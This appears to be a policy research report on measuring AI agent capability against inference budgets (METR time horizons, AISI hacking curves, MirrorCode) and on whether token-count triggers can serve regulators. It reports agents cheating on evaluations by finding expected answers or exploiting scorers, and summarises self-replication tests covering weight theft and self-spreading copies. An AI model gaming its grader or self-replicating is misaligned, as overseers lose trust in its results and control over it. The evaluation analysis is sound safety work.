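When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates.

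About 80% of the task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR expects this noise to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, since the tasks that look longest will include many overestimates. Correcting for it might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

The fitted horizon can also fall when a model's results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. A larger budget that fixed only those failures could therefore make a model's horizon look shorter.

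Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder for models than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a budget increase that multiplies the horizon by ten could represent a small improvement or a large one.

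In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

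Longer tasks also need more tokens. For the cheapest successful runs on METR's software tasks and its own hacking tasks, AISI fitted a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1

If a one-hour task needs at least a million tokens, a ten-hour task would need 5 to 10 million and a 100-hour task 25 to 100 million. A budget ten times larger would be enough for tasks 10 to 27 times longer, but often the model cannot do those tasks at all. On AISI's hacking tasks, 20 times the budget lengthened the best models' horizon only about sevenfold, while the power law alone would have allowed at least twentyfold.

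AISI has published only a summary of this work and marks the full analysis as forthcoming, so outsiders cannot check the fit. One of its illustrations does not match the exponents. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 allows at most 60 times as many tokens, but the illustration suggests about a thousand times as many. The wording may be loose, but the illustration and the formula give very different token budgets for a week-long task.

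Using the cheapest run may also make the exponent look too high. Many models have solved the short tasks many times, so the cheapest successful run is likely to be unusually efficient, while a long task may have only one or two successes to choose from. Errors in the human completion times make the exponent look too low, because noise in the horizontal-axis variable flattens a fitted line.

Other evidence on the exponent is mixed. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning, also found that problems taking humans ten times as long require about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. This implies an exponent of nearly 1.2. The result comes from models answering questions, not from agents exploring files or running commands.

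The time a person needs for a single task is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the rank correlation between expert-rated difficulty and tokens used was 0.32. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The study counts all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones, so it doesn't contradict AISI's finding about the minimum. But a high token count is weak evidence that an agent was doing long or difficult work.

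The minimum number of output tokens needed to solve a task also falls as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the newest models needed about two thirds as many as the oldest on TerminalBench and about 80% as many on SWE-Bench Pro. These reductions are much smaller than in hacking.

### When a fourfold budget changed little

In March 2026, AISI cautioned that METR's results suggested that continued gains from large budgets "may not hold for all software engineering tasks". It was probably referring to a test METR had published a month earlier, as part of a comparison of its own simple agent software with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

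The length of METR's tasks is the more likely reason its results differ from AISI's. The model does not explain the difference, since Opus 4.5 was among the ten models still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. If a one-hour task needs a million tokens, AISI's power law implies that 8 million is enough for tasks of up to between 8 and 20 hours. Of METR's 228 tasks, 197 take less than eight hours, so the test left out most of the tasks that a larger budget could unlock.

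The agents may also have stopped too soon. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, judged its solution poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. An agent that does this leaves its remaining tokens unused. In AISI's hacking runs, by contrast, the agent could see whether it had succeeded and could keep trying.

METR's result is preliminary and covers one model in one piece of agent software. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That leaves room for a modest gain from more tokens, though comparisons of the same model on the same tasks are more precise than the interval suggests. The test is decent evidence that 8 million tokens was enough for that model on those tasks, but it cannot show what a larger budget would do on projects that take weeks.

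### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, tests projects of that length. Rein (2026) announced the first results in April in *MirrorCode*, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full launch in June. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times and compare the output with its own version's. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, from small utilities to bioinformatics tools.

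One MirrorCode task is to rebuild gotree, a program with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. In 14 hours and for $251, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a version that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. MirrorCode requires passing all of them, so the model did not solve the task. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the run cost between 37 cents and $3.14 per hour of the engineer's estimated time.

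The budgets are far larger than in any of the other tests. Attempts in the original paper could use a billion tokens, except on the largest programs, which had a separate budget. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Attempts could well run out of time before they run out of tokens, since one earlier run, which cost $2,600, lasted 19 days.

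The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Epoch AI's published scores do not show how performance changes with budget. The leaderboard uses ten times the paper's standard budget, but it also drops the small programs, uses fewer programming languages and adds the time limit, so its scores cannot be compared with the paper's. To show the effect of compute, Epoch AI would have to report the share of tasks each model had solved after 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens. However, McFadyen and colleagues cite the early MirrorCode results as evidence that extra compute helps in software engineering.

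MirrorCode is also a nearly ideal case for extra compute. The original program defines exactly what the agent's version should do, so the agent can find and fix its own mistakes for as long as the budget lasts. Few real projects have such an exact specification. The models may also have seen the original code in training, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and had failed on some that did. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the results as a whole, though Epoch AI does not rule out some effect.

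### Automated AI research

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, was an early attempt to compare agents with people on the same AI engineering problems at different time budgets. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents progressed quickly at first and then stalled, while people kept improving.

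Much of that test has since become too easy for newer models. METR found four public RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.5 failed at least half its runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of them and in 86% of runs on the fourth. The two models came out about three months apart, so the gain reflects a better model and is little evidence about the effect of inference budget.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) returns to the comparison between agents and people, using programming contests with no perfect answer, in which a judge scores each solution by its quality. It measures performance with Elo ratings, the system chess uses, in which a gap of d points corresponds to winning odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Repeated attempts have a predictable effect on that scale. If k + 1 attempts are equally good on average, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of k attempts beats a single one with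 odds of k to 1. The rating gain is

400 × log₁₀(k)

Every tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points. The study found that agents in one long run improved no faster than this after the first few times they summarised their history, while expert contestants improved faster as they spent more time. The old RE-Bench pattern therefore persists on these tasks, and one long run helps an agent no more than a series of fresh starts. The 400-point rule can't apply to tasks that need a minimum amount of work before any attempt can succeed, such as AISI's 32-step network attack.

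*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gave agents a more direct research task, improving another model through further training. A version of the agent that could draw on earlier experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic version. Each point gained took about 3.7 million extra tokens on school mathematics and 0.9 million on simple programming. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest test, 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, and the paper concludes that the gains from compute hit a ceiling on harder tasks.

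The results don't support so strong a conclusion. The 2025 AIME has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. That works out at about 4.2 million tokens per point, close to the figure for school mathematics. A difference of one answer could easily be due to chance, so the test can't distinguish a ceiling from steady improvement. The two agents also differed in ways other than token use.

METR has proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. Early results on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible were underwhelming, though newer models may do better. The measure depends on people gaining more than agents from extra money,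 as they did in RE-Bench, because otherwise there would be no such crossing point.

Evidence from inside AI companies is closer to actual research but cannot isolate the effect of compute. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose 62% between September and October, to $2,400. Models improved as spending rose, so the figures don't show which of the two raised the success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from similar company data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do on real research tasks.

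Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, so the finding reflects what people and models achieve together and is only indirect evidence of autonomy.

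Research also includes work that nobody can score automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. If an agent cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one, a larger budget may produce more bad ones.

### Self-replication

The best-known test of self-replication is RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025. It divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's parameters from its developer, installing the model on new machines, and staying on them. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 counting only the hardest version of each task. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled with identity checks and with setting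 up copies that kept running reliably.

Those headline figures credit repeated attempts but do not show how success changes with the number of tokens per run. They are also old. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

Extra compute would probably help with some stages more than others. Installing a model on a rented machine is ordinary software work with quick feedback, but passing an identity check may require documents that more reasoning can't produce. As in an attack on a network, the model would need to succeed at every stage, so a failed identity check could stop it at any budget. A successful copy would run on machines where no evaluator or provider sets its inference budget.

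### When the agent cheats

All these measurements assume that a recorded success is a real one, but agents sometimes cheat, for example by finding the expected answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The measured success rate then depends on how evaluators count those runs. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in three of ten runs, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators discard the runs where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

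In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Horizons would take about 13 months to grow that much at the 89-day doubling time METR measured for models released since 2024.

The gap is partly due to extrapolation. Both higher figures far exceed the length of METR's longest task, so small differences in the success rate on a few long tasks change them greatly. Only the lowest figure is within the range METR considers reliable, but it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

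Cheating can also distort a scaling curve, as on AISI's cyber ranges, because longer runs give an agent more time to find a shortcut and give evaluators longer transcripts to check. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review each flagged run.

Epoch AI designed MirrorCode to make cheating impossible. It hides about a third of the tests from the agent and scores the agent's code on a separate machine that has no copy of the original program. When Epoch's researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded. These precautions work because the correct output is known exactly, which is rarely true of research or of any task that needs human judgement to score.

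## Can these curves tell a regulator where to set the trigger?

A regulator writing a per-task trigger into law would have to turn a scaling curve into a number of tokens. Hacking is the only hazard where anyone can try this properly, because long software tasks give mixed results and nobody has published a controlled curve for weapons-relevant biology.

### A worked example

The March 2026 post by AISI and Irregular gives a hypothetical example in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. These numbers are not test results, but a straight line between them on a logarithmic axis has the same shape as AISI's real hacking curves.

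The budget grows 25-fold and success rises by 25 points, so the slope is

m = 25 / log₁₀(25) ≈ 17.9 points per tenfold increase

If the regulator wants duties to begin once success reaches T per cent, the trigger is

B = 2 million × 10^((T − 5) / m)

For T = 20, this gives about 14 million tokens. If the true slope were 25% lower, the same formula would give about 26 million.

| Success rate at which duties begin | Slope 25% higher | Slope as in the example | Slope 25% lower |
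|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 million | 3.8 million | 4.7 million |
| 20% | 9.4 million | 13.8 million | 26 million |
| 30% | 26 million | 50 million | 146 million |

Real tests could easily get the slope wrong by that much. A slope 25% lower means a gain of about 19 points between 2 and 50 million tokens, instead of the example's 25. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, as in AISI's later work, the standard error of a 25-point gain would be only 2.3 points if all 355 runs were independent. But models tend to get the same tasks right each time. If all five attempts at a task ended the same way, the test would contain just 71 independent results and the standard error would be about 5 points. The actual standard error lies between these two values, so a test of this size might not distinguish a trigger of 14 million tokens from one of 26 million.

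### The curve has no point where danger begins

In the example, every doubling of the budget adds the same 5.4 points, so the curve gives no reason to set the trigger at 14 million tokens rather than 7 or 28 million. The gain from each extra million tokens does vary, from about 3.9 points at a budget of 2 million to 0.16 points at 50 million. But that gain is largest at the smallest budgets, so a trigger based on it would be low enough to catch almost every job.

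A better candidate for the trigger is the budget that minimizes an attacker's cost per success. In the example, the cost-per-success formula gives a budget of only 2.9 million tokens, at which about 7.8% of runs succeed. An attacker who could retry freely would therefore stay well below a 14-million-token trigger.

The cut-off has to come from a judgement about what success rate is acceptable, which depends on facts that aren't in the scaling curves. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent job in a million is an attack, a successful attack does $10 million of damage, and a check costs $1 per job and always stops the attack. The check is worth paying for when the attacker's success rate is above 10%, which puts the trigger at 3.8 million tokens. If only one job in three million is an attack, the break-even success rate is 30% and the trigger is 50 million tokens.

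A threefold change in the share of attacks moved the trigger thirteenfold. The trigger is this sensitive because the axis is logarithmic, so tolerating a success rate ten percentage points higher multiplies the trigger by 3.6. A regulator is unlikely to know the share of attacks to within a factor of three.

### An average can hide the task that matters

An average success rate of 20% could mean that an agent has a one-in-five chance on every task, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. If one of the tasks is breaking into software that many hospitals use, the two agents pose very different threats.

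Suppose the hospital task is one of 100, and a new model always solves it at any budget, while the old model never did. The average score would rise by one point. In the worked example, that would lower the trigger only from 13.8 million tokens to 12.1 million, so the rule would hardly reflect the most important change between the models.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that curves for a whole benchmark can hide large differences between its tasks. For example, about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, while models solved others with far fewer. A trigger of 14 million tokens would miss a dangerous task that models can solve with far fewer.

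A single task can have a natural threshold even when the average has none. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a trigger just below that would have caught every complete attack in those tests. But that figure comes from one simulated network and the models available by mid-2026. On AISI's shorter hacking exercises, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as one released a year earlier. If the minimum for the network attack fell at the same rate, it would be about 7.5 million tokens in a year, well within the range of ordinary programming work.

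### Harmless work above the trigger, harmful work below it

The usual limits on two standard software benchmarks already overlap with the hazardous range. TerminalBench runs can typically use up to 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro runs up to 16 million. The benchmarks set their limits in hours or turns, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to tokens by checking how many their own runs had used after 3.3 hours or 250 turns. The figures are therefore approximate ceilings, and many programming jobs finish well below them.

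Actual token use on another harmless task shows the same overlap. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tests agents on designing the physical layout of analog chips. GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million tokens per task on average and scored 0.748, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used 34.5 million and scored 0.478. A 14-million-token trigger would tend to flag GLM-5.3 but not GPT-6 Astra, even though GLM-5.3 is the weaker model on this task.

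In the same benchmark, GPT-series agents made more tool calls on chips with more components, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.68. Token use there depended on job size and model efficiency, neither of which makes a job dangerous.

The overlap would also affect people defending networks. On the defensive questions in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and used roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. A security team that chose a cheaper model could be more likely to cross the trigger.

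Strong models solve many hacking exercises on very small budgets. On Cybench, counting all three attempts at each task, GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved task and DeepSeek v4 Flash, under its lower cap, cost $1.03. GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per attempt. Reaching 14 million tokens would have taken almost 700,000 tokens per call, so nearly all of its successes must fall far below the trigger.

| Job | Hazardous? | Tokens | Above 14 million? |
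|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench task, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Far below 14 million | No |
| TerminalBench, top of usual range | No | 7.3 million | No |
| Chip layout, GPT-6 Astra | No | 11.2 million on average | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro, top of usual range | No | 16 million | Yes |
| Complete attack on AISI's 32-step network | Yes | At least 30 million | Yes |
| Chip layout, GLM-5.3 | No | 34.5 million on average | Yes |

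The trigger misclassifies three of these six jobs. Raising it to 20 million would stop it from flagging the SWE-Bench Pro run, but it would still miss the Cybench task and flag GLM-5.3's chip layouts. Lowering it enough to catch the Cybench task would flag almost everything else. Six jobs are too few to estimate error rates, and Cybench tasks are practice exercises whose solutions do no harm in themselves. Still, the table shows both hazardous and harmless jobs at each end of the range.

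False alarms would vastly outnumber real attacks even if large budgets were much more common among attackers. Suppose, as before, that one job in a million is an attack, and that half of attacks but only 5% of ordinary jobs exceed the trigger. Out of ten million jobs, the trigger would flag five of the ten attacks and about 500,000 ordinary jobs. Only about one flagged job in 100,000 would be an attack, so any duty the trigger imposed would have to be cheap and mostly automatic.

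As prices per token fall, more attackers will also be able to afford budgets above any fixed trigger. An attacker could also avoid the trigger by splitting a job into parts that each stay below it.

### The same budget gives different models different abilities

With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks is about 40 minutes for one slightly older model and roughly two hours for the best models. A rule based only on token count would treat these models the same.

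We can roughly estimate how far apart the triggers would need to be from the horizons at 50 million tokens, which are about 4 hours for the older model and 14 hours for the best models. If each horizon grows as a power of the budget, the older model needs about 16 million tokens to reach the two-hour horizon that the best models reach with 2.5 million. A trigger at 14 million tokens would flag the older model on two-hour hacking tasks but not the better ones.

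A regulator more worried about four-hour tasks would need a trigger of 50 million tokens for the older model and about 7 million for the best ones. These estimates use only two points per model, one of them the doubtful 14-hour horizon, so the sevenfold gap could be considerably smaller or larger. Even so, a single trigger for all models would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

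Setting a separate trigger for each model would require a new curve for every release, including the expensive runs at high budgets. It is unclear how much those runs would cost. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) cites AISI for a cost of roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per run of a frontier model on its cyber range, whereas McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per run for the original study.

At 100 million tokens per run, the higher figure implies $30 to $50 per million tokens, well above even the $10 that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's uncached input. It probably reflects a much more expensive model or a different way of counting. If it is right for Mythos Preview, each of the model's three complete attacks in April cost $10,000 to $17,000. That is at least $500 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need, so the attack would no longer be cheap compared with hiring one.

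AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but it still lists this as an open question. It also plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding where a model stops solving new tasks as its budget grows. None of the ten models it tested on hacking exercises had levelled off at 50 million tokens, so the minimum for those exercises may be higher.

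Forecasting is more advanced for repeated attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how often a model would give harmful answers, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, when it received many more requests than evaluators had tested. They estimated each request's probability p of producing such an answer, then fitted a line to the ten requests with the highest p. They assumed that −ln p for the top request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

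For example, suppose the best of 100 requests works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The value of −ln p has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 will work 10% of the time and the best of 100,000 will work 32% of the time. An evaluator could predict a serious problem from 1,000 requests that almost always failed.

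When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most effective request, the share across all their settings was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour. This is another reason to distrust averages when the danger lies in a few cases.

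An error of up to ten times is acceptable for deciding which models to examine more closely but too large for setting a trigger, because a true success rate of 2% could be estimated as anything from 0.2% to 20%. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, whereas real attackers adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests to check success rates predicted from far fewer attempts. The most common method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%. They did better by assuming that the success rates of individual problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two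 parameters, and fitting it directly to the counts of successes and failures.

The parameters α and β matter because two benchmarks with the same average success rate on one attempt, α / (α + β), can have very different success rates over more attempts.

| Distribution of success rates | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 19 | 5% | 84% |
| α = 0.1, β = 1.9 | 5% | 34% |

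In the first case, most problems have a small but real chance of success, while in the other, a few are easy and most are nearly impossible. Telling the two cases apart requires information about the hardest problems, so Kazdan and colleagues spend most of their test budget on those. They cannot measure success rates below one in 10,000 from their data.

Neither method applies to a single longer run. Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, and they explicitly exclude methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts or repairs its code after running it. A hacking agent works that way for tens of millions of tokens.

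The evidence suggests that straight-line forecasts for long runs can err in either direction. In *When Agents Slow Down*, agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on all four benchmarks, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked early and then shrank. A line fitted to the steep part would have overestimated their later results. On AISI's network, there were no complete attacks below 30 million tokens, so a line fitted to that range would have wrongly predicted none at any budget.

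Looking at the start of a run doesn't help much either. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked language models and statistical methods to forecast the rest of 682 AI training runs from their first 20%. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best language models scored 0.66 on smooth curves of training error and 0.43 on noisy curves of reward. In an extension to research agents, the forecast for a single agent's run was no better than assuming its score would stay the same.

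Several runs at the same task were more informative. Together, they could be used to rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a correlation of 0.72. This could help AISI choose which tasks deserve expensive runs, but a regulator setting a trigger would need to know how large the improvement would be and at what budget it would arrive.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* proposes another shortcut, giving models hints of varying strength and using the results to predict their accuracy without hints. But it forecasts accuracy across models, not across inference budgets, and only one of the five model families it uses was built as a series of sizes with the same training recipe. Evaluators could try something similar on a cyber range by starting low-budget runs partway through the attack. That would measure the later steps, but it would miss early mistakes that hurt the agent later.

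### What the curves can do

These curves are most useful for showing that a low-budget test can miss a capability altogether. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tasks for training other models, gives an example outside hacking. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes on the same 24 tasks. Much of the gain came from getting the difficulty right, which an agent can only learn by running the target model on a draft and adjusting it. The comparison covers one model and two attempts per task, and the two set-ups differed in some other respects, but a nearly threefold increase is hard to dismiss. The hacking results showed that low-budget tests can miss hazardous capabilities too. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the high-budget figure if it expects well-funded attackers. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the low end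 of the curve also matters, because it shows what people with few resources could do.

For a given model, the curves can also rank budgets. On an undefended target where the agent can tell whether it has broken in, a run with 50 million tokens can do everything the same run could do with 5 million, and sometimes more. A company could use the curves to judge whether a spending cap would restrain a particular model. On Cybench, for example, a cap of 80 cents per attempt would have restricted Claude Opus 4.8 but barely affected GPT-5.5.

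## What rules have been proposed to deal with capability that depends on compute?

A scaling curve can show that a test with little inference compute missed a capability, but legislators can't use it to determine where danger begins. Some proposals for dealing with inference compute add it to a model's training compute, and others would require developers to test at large budgets or disclose the largest budget they offer. Most don't use inference compute as a trigger for duties. A few would attach duties to heavy use, though none of these quite sets a per-task trigger.

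### Adding inference to the training total

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list four ways a developer could build a powerful model while staying under a training compute threshold such as the EU's. One is to use far more inference compute than is normal for a model of that size. They propose that a regulator work out how much additional training would have brought the same improvement, add that to the model's actual training compute, and treat the model as over the threshold if the total exceeds it.

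Counting inference toward a training-compute threshold requires an exchange rate between the two, usually stated in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ord's rule of thumb counts each extra order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations would need 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 extra orders of inference, or about 27 times the usual amount, to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. A model trained with 10^23 operations would need about 720 times the usual amount.

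Pistillo and Villalobos use two rates for how much training compute can be saved by using more inference compute. For most capabilities, two to three orders of magnitude more inference saves about two orders of magnitude of training, after which performance usually levels off. In mathematics and coding, gains continue for longer, and five to six orders of magnitude more inference saves three to four orders of magnitude of training.

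Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. He averaged the top ten models in each band of training compute and token use, then compared how many tokens each training band needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert science knowledge. The lower band needed 1.6 million tokens and the higher band 111,300, a ratio of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. He also counted tokens rather than operations. A token usually takes fewer operations on a model trained with less compute, so the difference in computation is probably smaller still.

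The rates look similar when applied to the same case:

| Exchange rate | Extra inference for a 10^24 model to count as 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Ord | 27 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most capabilities | 10 to 32 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 18 to 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 times |

Ord's figure and Pistillo and Villalobos's figure both draw on a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote. Only Ruiloba Portilla's figure comes from separate data, so the agreement among the three is less reassuring than it looks.

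Nobody fitted any of these rates to hazardous tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate theirs with mathematics and coding benchmarks on which a model writes many answers and is scored on the best one. That method works only if someone or something can recognise the best answer. A hacker usually can, but a novice with a biology protocol usually can't.

The nearest equivalent for hacking is AISI's finding that a 20 times larger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon about as much as 13 months of new releases did. But that figure compares inference with calendar time, and it depends on a doubtful 14-hour estimate. A regulator who applied 0.7 to cyberattacks or virology would be guessing.

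### How much inference is normal?

Even with an accurate exchange rate, "27 times the usual amount" means nothing unless the rule defines the usual amount. Pistillo and Villalobos offer a definition, which Ord's rule lacks, but theirs shows how hard it is to write one.

They measure inference compute per request, and put the normal level for a model trained with 10^24 operations at about 10^11 operations. But that is roughly the compute needed for a single token. With the standard ratio of parameters to training data, such a model would have about 90 billion parameters and use about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.8 × 10^11 operations.

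An answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore be more than three orders of magnitude above the baseline, which by their general rate is equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Read literally, the rule would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, well over the EU threshold, whenever it wrote a page or two.

The paper's example has the same problem. A developer uses 10^15 operations per request instead of 10^11, which the paper describes as an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four. On the model above, 10^15 operations are enough for about 5,500 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed almost three times that many reasoning tokens in a single response.

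A workable baseline would have to be much higher and vary by type of work, because a short chat answer and a 16-million-token software job can both be normal use.

One doubt Pistillo and Villalobos raise about their own recommendation is that extra inference makes every request more expensive, so a developer might find it uneconomic to avoid the threshold this way. That is reasonable for a company serving millions of customers, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. As Ord points out, someone could use an enormous amount of inference on a few important tasks.

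Their other doubt is about mathematics and coding. If inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute there, regulators would have to monitor models trained with as little as 10^22 operations. Hundreds of models are above 10^23, and more are above 10^22. The evidence that large inference budgets help is also strongest for software and hacking, so the rule would be hardest to enforce in the areas that most need it.

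*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests a version that avoids the conversion. A law could cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them further to make good use of large inference budgets. A regulator could then classify a model before anyone used it. The boundary would be vaguer, though, because someone has to decide what kind of further training counts, and almost every leading model now gets some.

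### Testing at large budgets and disclosing them

Another group of proposals leaves the thresholds alone and changes the tests. The most specific comes from Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It has three parts:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can choose for one call to the model, backed by signed technical specifications and logs.
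- They would run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum and at several budgets.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

These require no new scientific research, and Caparelli Piochi would add them to the technical annexes of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

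His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that training compute is a loose guide to ability. It is weaker evidence about inference compute, because both are reasoning models, and R1 could have caught up through better training methods without using more compute per question.

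The declaration's more serious weakness is that it applies to a single call, while an agent makes hundreds or thousands of calls in a run. In AISI's hacking tests, each response could contain up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, while the whole run could use 50 million tokens. A developer could truthfully declare "16,000 tokens per call" without telling readers how many tokens the whole run could use. The paper notes that agents multiply the compute spent on a task, but the declaration it proposes doesn't capture this.

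Some models have no maximum inference budget to declare, because customers who pay for API access can keep calling them until their money runs out. The useful figure for a tester is the amount a plausible attacker could spend, which is tens of dollars per run for many of AISI's hacking tasks.

Most of the cost of testing at several budgets comes from the highest one, because runs with a high cap also show how the model would have done at every lower cap, as in McFadyen and colleagues' curves. Testing would cost a few thousand dollars per model for AISI's hacking exercises but could cost far more for long software projects.

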